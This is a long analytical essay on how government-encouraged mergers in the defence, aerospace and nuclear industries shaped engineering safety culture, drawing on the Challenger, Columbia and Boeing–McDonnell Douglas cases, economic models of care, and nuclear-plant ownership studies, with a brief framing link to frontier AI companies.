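# What State-Encouraged Consolidation Did to Engineering Safety Cultures, and What It Implies for AI

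## What safety culture is and how a merger could change it

In the decades after the Cold War, governments helped reduce the number of companies that built much of the world's military aircraft, rockets, warships and telephone networks. Some urged firms to combine, as Pentagon officials did at a dinner for defence executives in 1993. Others paid part of the cost, arranged the deals themselves or deliberately allowed them, because they regarded the industry as strategic. All of these count as state-encouraged consolidation. A national champion is a firm that a government favours because it expects the country to gain from the firm's success.

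Arguments about these mergers have mostly concerned prices, jobs and military strength. But mergers may also change how carefully engineers work, and in these industries a careless decision can bring down an airliner or cut off a country's emergency calls. Whether the surviving firms became more careful or more complacent matters now because governments are drawing frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, closer to the state for national security reasons.

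### What the term means

The phrase "safety culture" came into use after the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, when experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used it in their review. Their later report, *Safety Culture* (1991), usually called INSAG-4, defines it as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which makes sure that nuclear safety issues get, "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted by their significance". The last phrase means that attention should be in proportion to the danger. The IAEA's later definition, reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), covers protection and safety in general, not only at nuclear plants.

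The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave a broader definition after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry in 2003, killing its crew of seven. Its *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) defines organisational culture as the "basic values, norms, beliefs, and practices that characterize the functioning of an institution", or more simply "the way we do things here". The board added that a culture can outlast reorganisations and the departure of key people. If so, a merger may change very little for years, and two cultures may persist within one company.

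Safety culture is the shared habits and beliefs that determine how an organisation treats hazards, bad news and pressure to save time or money. Some parts of it are easier to change than others. *Safety Culture* (2024), a National Academies review for the US aviation regulator, uses a three-layer scheme from the organisational theorist Edgar Schein. The surface layer is artifacts, such as logos, office layouts and the known ways to get ahead. The next is the values that a firm professes in its policies and mission statements. The deepest is the assumptions that people share but can't put into words. A merger can replace the logo in a week and rewrite the policies within a year. The assumptions, which determine what an engineer does with an awkward test result, change last.

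The IAEA group held that good practices are necessary but "not sufficient if applied mechanically". One of its test questions is what a maintenance worker would do on reaching a step in a written procedure that looked like a mistake. Workers at two factories with the same manual could give opposite answers. The group also expected every organisation to respond to its description of safety culture with "But this is what we do already". NASA officials later made a similar claim to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, saying that any employee could halt an operation at the first sign of a problem. The board concluded that this picture "did not reflect reality".

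### How people measure it, and how the measures mislead

Accidents in high-risk industries are so rare that the number of them depends heavily on luck, which makes it a poor test of whether a merger changed safety. In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research body of the US Congress, put the space shuttle's reliability at between 97 and 99 per cent. At 98 per cent, it calculated, NASA had an even chance of losing an orbiter within 34 flights, since 0.98 to the power of 34 is about 0.5. NASA flew 87 missions without a loss between the shuttle's return to flight in 1988 and the Columbia accident. The chance of a run that long was about 17 per cent if the risk on each flight was 2 per cent, and about 42 per cent if it was 1 per cent. Almost fifteen years of flights were therefore barely enough to distinguish one programme from another twice as dangerous. A merger could double the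 risk without anyone noticing for that long, or halve it and still be blamed for an accident that happened by chance.

Researchers therefore look for signs that turn up more often. The most common tool is a staff survey, which gives a snapshot that specialists call the safety climate. There is some evidence that survey results are related to safety performance. Strauch (2015), in *Can we examine safety culture in accident investigations, or should we?*, reviews a study of US nuclear plants by Morrow and colleagues. Plants whose staff gave better answers tended to do better on measures such as unplanned reactor shutdowns and inspectors' findings, though the relationships were moderate.

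Surveys have also failed badly. Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compared a 2003 survey on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas installation, with two investigations of a very serious incident there a year later. Strauch recounts that before the incident, workers believed people on the platform followed procedures and reported mishaps. The investigation, a second questionnaire and more than 150 interviews showed that people did considerably less of both.

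A Dutch case had an even shorter gap between survey and accident. Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, re-examined a survey of a Royal Netherlands Air Force helicopter squadron taken a few weeks before one of its helicopters struck a light post with its rotor blades in 2013. For each of 28 sets of five descriptions, ranging from a careless workplace to an exemplary one, staff picked the closest match. The squadron was rated very mature in balancing safety against the mission and in handling rule-breaking, the same two areas that accident investigators named as causes. However, only 31 of the squadron's 76 members answered, and one accident cannot show that such surveys are inversely related to safety in general, which the paper's title suggests.

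Surveys are probably better at ranking many similar plants than at confirming that a single plant has no problem, and a merger usually gives researchers only one firm to study. Layoffs also change who answers, and people who fear for their jobs may answer cautiously. Low response rates are a problem even without a merger. The National Academies committee noted rates of 30 and 37 per cent in two surveys at the US aviation regulator, compared with 70 per cent or more at the nuclear regulator. An earlier National Academies report nonetheless advised operators and contractors to assess their safety cultures regularly, because the results may give early warning of problems that incident rates reveal too late.

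Defect and incident reports are much more numerous. The IAEA group suggested tracking unplanned shutdowns, the backlog of work orders and the time safety systems are out of action. But many such figures depend on people's willingness to report problems. A rise in reports may mean more faults or more honesty, and a manager who punishes errors will receive fewer reports. Firms can also track the wrong hazard, since a low rate of cuts and falls is a poor measure of the risk of an explosion. BP emphasised its workers' personal safety in the years before an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005.

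Official inquiries give the richest evidence, because investigators can read the memos and question the people who wrote them. But investigators already know the outcome when they judge a firm's decisions. Firms that have the same bad habits but avoid an accident never face an inquiry, so inquiries can't show how common those habits are. Strauch, who worked at the US National Transportation Safety Board, quotes an editorial complaint that it has become "convenient" for investigators to bundle their findings into a verdict of inadequate safety culture. He proposes that they identify particular company decisions and trace the logic that connects each one to the accident, an approach that would also work well for judging mergers.

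### Normalization of deviance

In January 1986 the shuttle Challenger disintegrated 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who was looking for a case of organisational misconduct, started from an inquiry report and at first saw "amoral, calculating managers", as she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She came to disagree with the report after reading the original documents, which showed that NASA had a clear procedure for deciding on launches and that its people had consistently followed it.

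Their idea of normal had shifted. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas, and the designers had not expected the gas to damage them. When it did, engineers studied the damage and decided that the joint could tolerate it, and the shuttle flew again. Several flights went well, and when the erosion came back, the engineers had seen it before. Each safe return made further damage easier to accept. In this way, Vaughan says in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger tragedy*, "they continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". The day before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer advised against flying below 53°F. They lacked the data to persuade the managers, and Challenger lifted off at 36°F.

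Vaughan named this drift the normalization of deviance, and it can happen without anyone intending harm. A passage from her book in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* describes engineers and managers together arriving at a view that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong". Pressure to keep flying contributed, but the people involved could not easily see the drift. The effect of a merger is therefore hard to predict. It might bring in newcomers who ask why the seal is burning at all, or it might retire the last people who remember that the design allowed for no burning.

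### Buyers, builders and checkers

In the defence and space industries, the prime contractor is the firm that holds the main contract for a weapon or spacecraft and manages the other suppliers. Civil aviation has a similar arrangement, and safety can fail when one firm hands work to another. The National Academies' *Integrated Safety Management Across the Lifecycle and Across Organizations* (2024) recounts the crash of ValuJet Flight 592 in 1996. A maintenance contractor had delivered 144 expired oxygen generators to the airline without the proper caps over their firing pins, and with labels that led ValuJet's workers to think they were empty. The generators started a fire in the hold. US investigators blamed both the contractor and ValuJet, which had failed to oversee it. The National Academies committee concluded that a lead firm still carries the safety risk when it outsources parts and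 labour.

The prime contractor in turn often has only one major customer, such as a defence ministry. A market with one dominant buyer is called a monopsony. The buyer can insist on extra tests and pay for them, but it can just as easily insist on a lower price or an earlier delivery, and the supplier has few other places to sell. Once mergers have left only one seller too, neither side can replace the other.

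A second check is a review of safety-critical work by people who do not answer to those who did it. The IAEA group wanted large organisations to keep independent units that monitor safety and report to senior management. It also recommended regular reviews by competent people outside the normal chain of command, to bring "fresh judgement to bear". A second check is one of the few defences against the drift that Vaughan described, but it is expensive and can look like duplication in a year without accidents.

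### The routes from a merger to more or less care

Consolidation could act on safety culture through any of six routes, and each of them could run either way.

| What changes | How care could fall | How care could rise |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | After a failure, the buyer has nowhere else to take its orders. | No competitor is waiting to win by promising something faster or cheaper. |
| Workforces | People with clashing habits share one project, and veterans who know why a rule exists leave. | The more careful firm's methods spread, and newcomers question faults that insiders had accepted. |
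| Second checks | Managers see two sets of reviewers and cut one. | A larger firm can afford specialist reviewers and laboratories. |
| The regulator | The state cannot shut down its only producer without hurting itself, and it leans on that producer's experts. | Inspectors can concentrate on one firm and get to know it well. |
| Shared designs | One faulty part or piece of software disables many systems at once, a common-cause failure. | Engineers who find a fault can correct it everywhere. |
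| Money | Owners take the savings as profit. | Steady orders relieve commercial pressure and pay for more testing. |

Several of these routes can operate in the same firm at once and partly cancel out. A company may no longer have to rush to beat a competitor, but lose its independent reviewers in the same year. Its overall safety record would then show little change, even though both changes were important. Examining each route separately is more likely to reveal them.

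### Telling the merger apart from everything else

The post-Cold War mergers coincided with other changes, any of which could have weakened safety without a merger. Military budgets were falling, which was the main reason for the mergers. Firms were laying off experienced staff, and many listed companies were focusing more on raising shareholder returns. A decline in safety after a merger is therefore not enough to show that the merger caused it.

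The shuttle programme shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of consolidation from those of budget cuts. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the programme's budget lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade, and its workforce fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. In 1996, NASA began to hand shuttle operations to a single prime contractor. About half of the job losses had happened by then, before the new contract could have had much effect, which suggests the budget was to blame. But the largest one-year drop came in 1997, just after the handover began, so the contract could also be blamed.

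A good comparison would set a merged firm beside a similar firm that stayed independent and went through the same cuts. The quantity of interest is the change at the merged firm minus the change at the other:

effect of the merger = (merged after − merged before) − (independent after − independent before)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that serious defects per hundred aircraft rise from 10 to 16 at the merged firm and from 10 to 14 at the independent one. The merger then accounts for 2 of the 6 extra defects, and conditions common to both firms account for the other 4. This calculation assumes that defects would have risen equally at both firms without the merger. It fails if the merged firm was already in decline, a common reason for selling a company, or if the merger changed what counts as a defect.

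Layoffs also make it harder to isolate a merger's effect on safety culture. They are a competing explanation if the firm would have cut the jobs anyway. But if it merged in order to close duplicate plants, the layoffs are part of what the merger did, and controlling for them would hide the merger's effect.

The larger difficulty is that when a country has only one or two producers left, no independent firm remains to compare them with. The remaining evidence is weaker but still usable. Researchers can check whether the trouble began before or after the merger, whether it appeared first in the plants and teams the merger affected, and whether documents connect a particular decision to the new owners or structure. The most valuable cases are those in which only one thing changed, such as a merger in a growing market or a deep budget cut without a merger. Improvements deserve the same suspicion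 as declines, since a supplier that took more care after a merger may have done so because a recent disaster had frightened its customer.

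## How governments brought the mergers about

Governments' tools for encouraging mergers differ in how much choice they leave companies. The mildest is a signal that there will soon be too little work for every company, and the strongest is ownership, since a state can combine firms it owns. In the 1990s the United States relied mostly on signals, payments and clearances. Several European governments, and later Russia, used the stronger tools.

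### The Pentagon dinner

In 1993 the US defence secretary, Les Aspin, and his deputy, William Perry, gave a dinner for the heads of the country's biggest defence companies. According to *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025), Perry told the 20 to 25 guests that the shrinking budget could not support all their companies. He predicted that some would go out of business and encouraged companies to combine. Norman Augustine, who then ran the aerospace company Martin Marietta, named the evening the Last Supper.

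The guests had good reason to take the warning seriously. The Pentagon's procurement budget fell from about $125 billion in 1985 to about $44 billion in 1997, in constant prices, according to testimony to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission (1997), one of the two US agencies that review mergers. *The Distillation of the Defense Industry* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1998) reports that a Pentagon study in 1993 concluded that the country needed only two of its five makers of fighter aircraft and one of its three makers of bombers. Officials said they would let the market decide which companies survived. "We will stand by and watch it happen," Perry later said of the companies that would fail.

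A signal like this is unusually powerful in a market with a single buyer, but executives had heard it before. In 1992 Donald Yockey, the Pentagon's head of acquisition under the previous president, told them that mergers were inevitable. Mullins sees little difference between the two messages, except that Yockey lamented the mergers and Perry encouraged them.

People usually sum up the result as a fall from 51 prime contractors to 5. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) gives this figure and names the five as Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. But in 1998 Air & Space Forces Magazine used the same numbers differently, tracing five large aerospace and electronics suppliers back to the 51 separate companies that had gone into them over 14 years. Its five included Litton, only the ninth-largest defence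 contractor, and left out General Dynamics. Some of the 51 had been major subcontractors, and the count began nine years before the dinner. On that reading, the figures don't show how many suppliers the Pentagon had left or how many mergers the dinner prompted.

The Department of Defense's report also gives counts for each type of weapon, which are more useful because they show how many alternatives the buyer had if one supplier let it down. Between 1990 and 1998, the number of US makers of tactical missiles fell from 13 to 3, of fixed-wing military aircraft from 8 to 3, and of expendable rockets from 6 to 2. The number of surface warship builders fell from 8 to 5 over the same period, and to 2 by 2020.

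### Paying for the mergers

On 21 July 1993 John Deutch, who had succeeded Yockey as head of acquisition, signed a memo that let companies charge the government for closing plants and cutting jobs after a merger, provided that the projected savings exceeded the costs. Under many defence contracts, the Pentagon's bill depends on the costs it allows the contractor to claim. It had long paid its share of such costs when a single company restructured, but had refused to do so on contracts that had passed to a new owner through a merger, because it saw no reason to pay more for the same work. Critics called the new policy "payoffs for layoffs".

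One of them was Lawrence Korb, a former Pentagon official, who complained in *Merger Mania* (1996) that Deutch had told neither Congress nor the armed services about the memo. Congress found out by accident nine months later, when Martin Marietta tried to recover about $60 million after buying General Dynamics' space division. The previous administration had rejected a similar $112 million claim from Hughes Aircraft. Korb warned that Lockheed Martin alone expected to receive at least $1 billion.

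The sums turned out to be smaller. In *Defense Industry Restructuring*, Cooper (1997) of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, told senators that the Pentagon had paid $179.2 million by September 1996. Pentagon auditors attributed only $18 million of this to Deutch's memo, because the Pentagon would have paid the rest under the old rules. GAO's final review, *Defense Industry* (1998), put payments for seven mergers at $314.7 million so far and the projected total at $856.2 million. The Lockheed–Martin Marietta merger accounted for $405.9 million of the projected total, well under half of Korb's figure.

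Help for laid-off workers was also a small part of the cost. Five merged groups had spent about $849 million on restructuring, including $88.9 million for severance and other support for people who lost their jobs. More than half of the total went toward disposing of or moving plants and equipment. But the critics objected to rewarding companies for cutting jobs at all, regardless of how much of the money went to workers.

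The Pentagon estimated that the mergers had saved it a net $2.1 billion. GAO agreed that they had cut operating costs but could not trace the savings to the prices of particular contracts. GAO also found that Lockheed Martin had credited its merger with cutting 1,153 support jobs at its missiles and space business in 1995. Lockheed had forecast before the merger that the business would shrink by 849 people that year, so many of those jobs would probably have gone anyway.

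From 1994, Congress required a senior official to certify that the savings should exceed the costs. For mergers after September 1996, it required projected savings of at least double the costs, unless the defence secretary found that the deal preserved a critical capability. Neither rule required a company to show how its cuts would affect engineering reviews or testing.

The money probably didn't persuade many firms to merge. Korb values the defence mergers of 1993 at $14.2 billion, and $18 million is trivial by comparison. Executives would have acted on what they expected to recover, and some expected a lot. But the payments probably mattered most as proof that the Pentagon meant what Perry had said.

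### Clearing Boeing's purchase of McDonnell Douglas

A government can also help a merger by choosing not to block it, though clearance was never automatic in the 1990s. The Federal Trade Commission told Congress that it had won court injunctions against two defence mergers and attached conditions to several more. Lockheed and Martin Marietta, for example, were leading rival bids for a $22 billion missile-warning satellite system, and each had an exclusive agreement with one of the two best sensor makers. When they merged in 1995, the commission freed the sensor makers to join other bidders as well.

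Boeing agreed to buy McDonnell Douglas in December 1996. Boeing already made about 60 per cent of the world's sales of large commercial aircraft, and the merger would leave Europe's Airbus as its only significant competitor. On 1 July 1997 the Federal Trade Commission voted four to one to allow the deal without conditions. The majority accepted that the merger appeared "on its face" to raise serious competition concerns. But the commission's staff had interviewed more than forty airlines, which agreed almost unanimously that McDonnell Douglas no longer had much influence on the market. The company had invested less than its rivals for decades, and its models lacked the common cockpits and engines that save airlines money on spare parts and pilot training. On the military side, the commission found no current or planned fighter contract for which the two firms were likely to compete, and the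 Pentagon wrote to say that competition would survive.

Commissioner Mary Azcuenaga dissented from the Federal Trade Commission's decision on airliners, calling that half of the merger "a classic case for challenge". McDonnell Douglas had won 4 per cent of orders in 1996 and had $7 billion of aircraft left to deliver, so it could still put some pressure on the other bidders. She also warned that allowing a merger because one firm had declined would give companies a reason to let a business decline. The majority replied that there was no evidence McDonnell Douglas had done this.

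The merger also needed the European Commission's approval, because both companies had large sales in Europe. The *Commission Decision of 30 July 1997 declaring a concentration compatible* (1997) records that McDonnell Douglas's share of the industry's order backlog fell from around 19 per cent in 1988 to around 6 per cent in 1996, which supports the American majority's view of where the company was heading. The Commission still concluded that the merger would strengthen Boeing's dominance, partly because McDonnell Douglas's military business would bring Boeing more government research money, more patents and more power over suppliers.

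Boeing won approval by accepting conditions. It gave up its rights under twenty-year exclusive contracts with American, Delta and Continental, and agreed to sign no new ones for ten years unless a rival offered one first. It promised to license patents from government-funded work to other aircraft makers and not to press suppliers to shun them. It also agreed to keep McDonnell Douglas's airliner division as a separate legal entity for ten years and to support the division's existing aircraft to the same standard as its own.

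The promise of support was somewhat relevant to safety because it covered spare parts and engineering help, but the European Commission wanted it mainly to stop Boeing from using spare parts as leverage to sell new aircraft. Keeping the division as a separate legal entity did not protect either company's engineering habits, because Boeing kept the right to manage it as it wished.

### The dispute over national champions

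In March 2024 Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called Boeing the "single best example" of why a national-champion strategy can be catastrophic (Bloomberg Law, *FTC’s Khan Says Boeing Monopoly Makes It ‘Too Big to Fail’*, 2024). She said policymakers wanted a national champion and got one through the 1997 merger. Without a domestic rival, she said, Boeing then spent less on innovation, let quality slip and came to treat its skilled workers as a cost.

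The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, replied with *Lina Khan’s Defective Critique of Boeing as “National Champion”*, which points out that the commission had expressly rejected this rationale. In 1997 the majority wrote that it had no power to approve an anticompetitive merger for the sake of trade, and that the national-champion argument was "almost certainly a delusion".

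ITIF traces the merger to defence policy instead. McDonnell Douglas had just lost its chance to build the Joint Strike Fighter, the next big American combat aircraft. The Pentagon wanted to preserve the company's skills and to give Lockheed Martin a stronger competitor. Boeing also still faced competition from Airbus, whose market share had doubled to about a third in the decade before the merger and continued to grow afterwards.

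The airline interviews gave the commissioners solid grounds for their vote, and the commission's statement is good evidence of why they voted as they did, but the statement is much weaker evidence about the rest of the government. On 13 July 1997 the Defense and Justice Departments told the European Commission that blocking the merger could harm US defence interests. Ten days later, Bill Clinton welcomed the deal in the White House's *Statement by the President on EU Approval of Boeing-McDonnell Douglas Merger* (1997) because it would promote "consolidation and efficiency" in the defence industry and preserve 14,000 jobs. ITIF itself recounts that the Pentagon sent an Air Force general to Brussels to argue for the merger, and that the White House prepared options for retaliation if the Europeans blocked it.

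Some of the disagreement is over what "national champion" means. Baer, a former US antitrust official, defines it as a large company that a government supports in the hope that it will compete better abroad, and he counts encouraging domestic mergers as support. ITIF applies the term in full only to companies with formal state backing, such as Airbus, and calls Boeing a champion only in the sense that it is the last American maker of large airliners.

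The merger was, on any reasonable reading, state-encouraged consolidation, since two departments and the president defended it as good for a strategic industry. But the reasons they gave were mostly military. Khan's account requires that officials set out to create a national champion in airliners, and there is little evidence that they did.

The two sides also have different explanations of how the merger could have made Boeing less careful. Khan blames the loss of competition. ITIF finds that implausible because Boeing still had to compete with Airbus, but accepts that McDonnell Douglas's finance-minded executives may have damaged Boeing's engineering culture. So the merger could have done harm even if ITIF is right about competition.

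### The limit in 1998, and the stronger tools

The US government finally opposed a very large defence merger in 1998, when Lockheed Martin tried to buy Northrop Grumman. The Justice Department sued on 23 March with the Pentagon's support, and Lockheed Martin withdrew on 16 July (Kitfield, *The End of Merger Mania*). According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the combined company would have received 28 per cent of the Pentagon's procurement and research budget.

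Officials worried most about vertical integration. A company that builds aircraft and also makes the radars and electronic defences inside them can pick itself as the supplier, and independent makers may never get to bid. William Cohen, then defence secretary, told Kitfield that the policy had not really changed. The industry had started with many companies and was down to about three major ones. Korb thought the same test should have stopped Boeing's merger a year earlier.

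By this time the Pentagon had to create competition by deciding which companies worked together, although it had promised to let the market decide. The Navy wanted bids for a new destroyer, a programme worth $25 billion, but only two shipyards were serious candidates, and they joined Lockheed Martin in the only bid the Navy received. Officials then pressed the companies to split up, and in June 1998 the Navy announced two competing teams.

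European governments were more open about arranging their industries. Charles Masefield of the UK Ministry of Defence said in 1998 that several national leaders had given European contractors their own "Last Supper" message. In 2000, after long political bargaining, three of the four partners in Airbus combined to form EADS. The French and Spanish governments already owned two of those partners, which together held about 42 per cent of Airbus in 1997.

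A state can merge companies it owns without having to persuade shareholders. Russia used this power in 2015, when it placed its space industry under a state corporation, Roscosmos. The United States had moved away from state ownership. Mullins notes that it cut the number of government facilities in its munitions industry from 28 to 13 between 1990 and 2001.

### Whether the mergers would have happened anyway

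Mullins argues that the dinner gets far too much of the blame for the mergers. Mullins cites an estimate that the number of companies supplying the Pentagon in key sectors fell from 118,489 to 38,007 between 1982 and 1987, during a military build-up. Foreign competition was driving many of them out of business. Takeover attempts had left Lockheed and Martin Marietta more indebted and more dependent on military orders. In 1989 the four largest makers of fighter aircraft already had 97 per cent of that market.

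The timing of two deals supports this view. Hughes bought General Dynamics' missile business in 1992, and Martin Marietta agreed to buy General Electric's aerospace division that November. Both deals are among the seven that the Pentagon later subsidised, but neither can have been a response to the 1993 dinner.

Mullins also draws on two statistical studies. Nayantara Hensel found that defence mergers followed the general level of mergers in the economy more closely than they followed Pentagon spending. This suggests that even the falling defence budget, which is part of the usual explanation, mattered less than conditions in the wider economy. Ryan Brady and Victoria Greenfield concluded that the industry would have consolidated even without the Pentagon's explicit approval.

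Together, these points make a strong case that Perry's speech did not cause the consolidation, but a weaker case that the state made little difference. Mullins accepts that the Pentagon may have sped up the mergers and helped some of them avoid antitrust challenges they deserved. Market pressure may explain why firms wanted to merge, but they still needed the government to allow it, and in 1998 it stopped a Lockheed Martin merger. The industry had one main customer and its mergers were subject to legal review, so it could hardly have shrunk so far against that customer's wishes.

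Mullins considers the government's loss of its own expertise the more damaging change. The Pentagon's acquisition workforce, which buys weapons and manages contracts, shrank by half between 1989 and 1999. The Navy shed most of its architects and engineers. Officials were therefore less able to question their suppliers just as they were losing the option to switch. These cuts could have weakened safety even if no companies had merged, so they are a serious rival explanation for failures that people attribute to consolidation.

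The table sets out the main aerospace cases. The last column shows how far the outcome depended on the state.

| Case | Year | Main tool | Strength of the state's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence mergers | 1993–97 | Signalling and paying | Moderate: companies chose their own partners, and several deals were already under way |
| Space shuttle operations | 1996 | Arranging | Strong: NASA decided to hand the work to a single prime contractor |
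| Boeing and McDonnell Douglas | 1997 | Clearing | Moderate: the companies proposed the deal, and officials defended it in Brussels |
| Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman | 1998 | Refusing to clear | Strong: the government's lawsuit ended the deal |
| EADS | 2000 | Arranging and owning | Strong: governments owned two of the three firms and bargained over the terms |
| United Launch Alliance, which combined Boeing's and Lockheed Martin's large rockets | 2006 | Clearing | Strong: the Pentagon backed a deal that joined its two main launch suppliers |
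| Roscosmos | 2015 | Owning | Very strong: the state reorganised an industry it already controlled |

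## How fewer rivals change a firm's reasons to be careful

Losing a rival removes both a punishment for accidents and a reason to hurry, so we can't predict the effect on safety just by counting the remaining competitors. We can use algebra to show what the effect depends on.

### A model of one firm

Suppose a firm chooses an amount of care, s, and each unit costs it k a year in tests, inspections and reviews. With no care at all, the chance of a serious accident in a year is p0. Each unit of care cuts the remaining chance by about 63 per cent, so the probability becomes p0·e^(−s). An accident costs the firm B, which includes repairs, compensation, fines and lost orders. The firm then tries to minimise its expected yearly cost:

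k·s + p0·e^(−s)·B

A little more care pays for itself as long as it reduces expected losses by more than it costs. Those losses fall at a rate equal to the accident probability multiplied by B, so the firm stops adding care when that product equals k. The accident probability it settles for is therefore:

p = k/B

The initial danger, p0, has dropped out. A firm with a more dangerous technology spends more on care but ends up accepting the same risk. (If p0 is already below k/B, the firm buys no care at all.)

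The figures below are invented, but they show how a merger could push the risk either way.

| Situation | k | B | Yearly accident probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1 million | $1 billion | 0.1% |
| Customers cannot leave, so an accident costs half as much | $1 million | $0.5 billion | 0.2% |
| A protected market doubles what the firm can lose | $1 million | $2 billion | 0.05% |
| Schedule pressure doubles the cost of care | $2 million | $1 billion | 0.2% |
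| Customers cannot leave, but the firm is in less of a hurry | $0.5 million | $0.5 billion | 0.1% |

B falls when customers have nowhere else to go, because the firm keeps orders it would otherwise have lost. It also falls if the state softens its penalties for a producer it depends on, as critics say happened with Boeing. But a firm in a protected market can expect years of comfortable profits, so it has more to lose than one that barely breaks even. This raises B only if someone is able and willing to cancel the programme or stop production.

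Schedule pressure raises k, because a test that delays a delivery costs the firm late penalties as well as its engineers' time. Losing a rival may relieve that pressure, and in the last row the relief exactly cancels the weaker punishment. Whether a merger makes a firm more or less careful depends on whether it changes k or B by the larger proportion, which is an empirical question.

B also leaves out harm to anyone other than the firm. If an accident did $4 billion of damage in total, the level of risk that minimises the total cost to everyone would be 0.025 per cent, a quarter of what the firm in the first row accepts. Firms with many rivals have this problem too.

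### The quiet life

The economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money* (Alchian and Kessel, 1962) quotes his reasoning. Near the most profitable level of output, a small error in output often makes little difference to profit, so getting it exactly right may not be worth the effort. Hicks also suspected that people in monopolistic positions would often be people who find extra effort increasingly unpleasant.

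Hicks was discussing output, but the care model has the same flat region. If the firm in the first row lets its risk double to 0.2 per cent, it saves about $0.7 million on care and adds $1 million to its expected losses, so it is only about $0.3 million a year worse off. A manager at a large manufacturer who wanted a quiet life could therefore double the danger to the public at almost no cost to shareholders. But a manager who minded accidents more than the work of preventing them could halve the risk for a net cost of about $0.2 million.

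Alchian and Kessel attributed slack management to limits on profit more than to monopoly alone. They expected better managers to buy control of a badly run monopoly, because it would be worth more if run well. But once a firm has earned all that its regulator allows, waste costs it nothing, and inefficiency becomes "a free good". Managers can then spend the surplus on lavish offices, congenial colleagues and procedures that spare executives trouble. Alchian and Kessel extended the argument to any firm so large that it fears state action if it looks too profitable, which could include a national champion. On this account, managers might spend extra money on test laboratories or on their own offices, depending on their preferences.

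In the blog post *competition and managerial slack* (2009), Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller describe how they tested the idea on American state laws that made hostile takeovers harder. After the laws passed, input costs, overheads and wages rose, but only in industries with weak competition. Investment and acquisitions did not change, so managers seem to have used their new freedom to avoid difficult work rather than to expand their firms. The results fit both Alchian and Kessel's account, since the threat of takeover had kept managers working hard, and Hicks's, since managers relaxed where there were few rivals. But overheads and wages don't measure safety, and a rise in overheads could even include spending on more inspectors.

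### Customers who have to stay

A monopolist that maximizes profit may still choose the wrong quality for its product. Michael Spence explained why in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975). A seller that charges everyone the same price judges an improvement by its value to the customers who are close to not buying, because they limit how much it can charge for the improvement. But the benefit to customers as a group depends on how much they value the improvement on average.

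A monopoly can provide too little quality or too much, because its choice can depend on the customers who are most hesitant to buy. Suppose a backup system adds $1 million to the cost of an aircraft. Most airlines would pay $2 million extra for it, but those most hesitant to buy the aircraft would pay only $0.5 million. If the manufacturer wants to keep the hesitant airlines, it can raise its price by only $0.5 million, so it leaves the system out. If the hesitant airlines instead valued the backup most, the manufacturer might include it even when most of its customers would rather have saved the money.

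Spence's argument assumes that buyers can judge what they are getting, but a lot of safety work is invisible to them. A defence ministry can judge better than most buyers because it can specify the tests and send people to watch them.

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways customers can respond when a supplier gets worse. They can leave (exit) or complain (voice). Economists usually favour exit, but a manager can't tell from a lost order what went wrong, and the most demanding customers may be the first to go. Hirschman had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from trucks. The shippers who might have forced an improvement had switched to trucks. In a passage that Washington Monthly quotes, he wrote that a "lazy monopoly" may even want to offer "limited opportunities for exit" to people "whose voice might be uncomfortable".

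When a merger leaves only one supplier, the ministry can no longer switch to another and has to press for changes by complaining. It could become a more persistent critic, because it will have to live with whatever the supplier builds. But complaints about a weld or a line of code have to come from people who understand them, and the Pentagon was cutting such staff while its suppliers merged.

### Nuclear plants under new owners

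The best statistics on ownership and safety come from American nuclear power. From the late 1990s, many US states deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent power producers. The industry also consolidated, until three companies controlled a third of its capacity. Because deregulation led to most of the mergers, it is hard to separate their effects using these sales. But the remaining reactors stayed with regulated utilities and can serve as a comparison.

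*Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) found that the changes were associated with a 10 per cent improvement in operating performance, worth $2.5 billion a year. The improvement came mainly from shorter outages. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (Karney, 2019) repeated the analysis with more years of data and found the same result for the sales.

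The new owners had much more to gain from keeping a reactor running, because the sales moved the cost of poor performance from the utilities' customers to shareholders. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (Picker, 2011) reports that an extra hour of operation brings a typical plant about $120,000 in profit. A fault that closes the plant for months therefore became very expensive, which raises B. But a one-day precautionary shutdown also costs about $2.9 million, which raises k. Theory alone does not determine which change matters more.

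*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compares the change in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with the change at those they kept. It measures safety by initiating events (unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction), fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety improved after the sales, even though the plants were producing more electricity. Unsafe events are rare and the estimates are noisy, so Hausman (2014) is more cautious in a summary of the research, describing the sold plants' record as "if anything" better.

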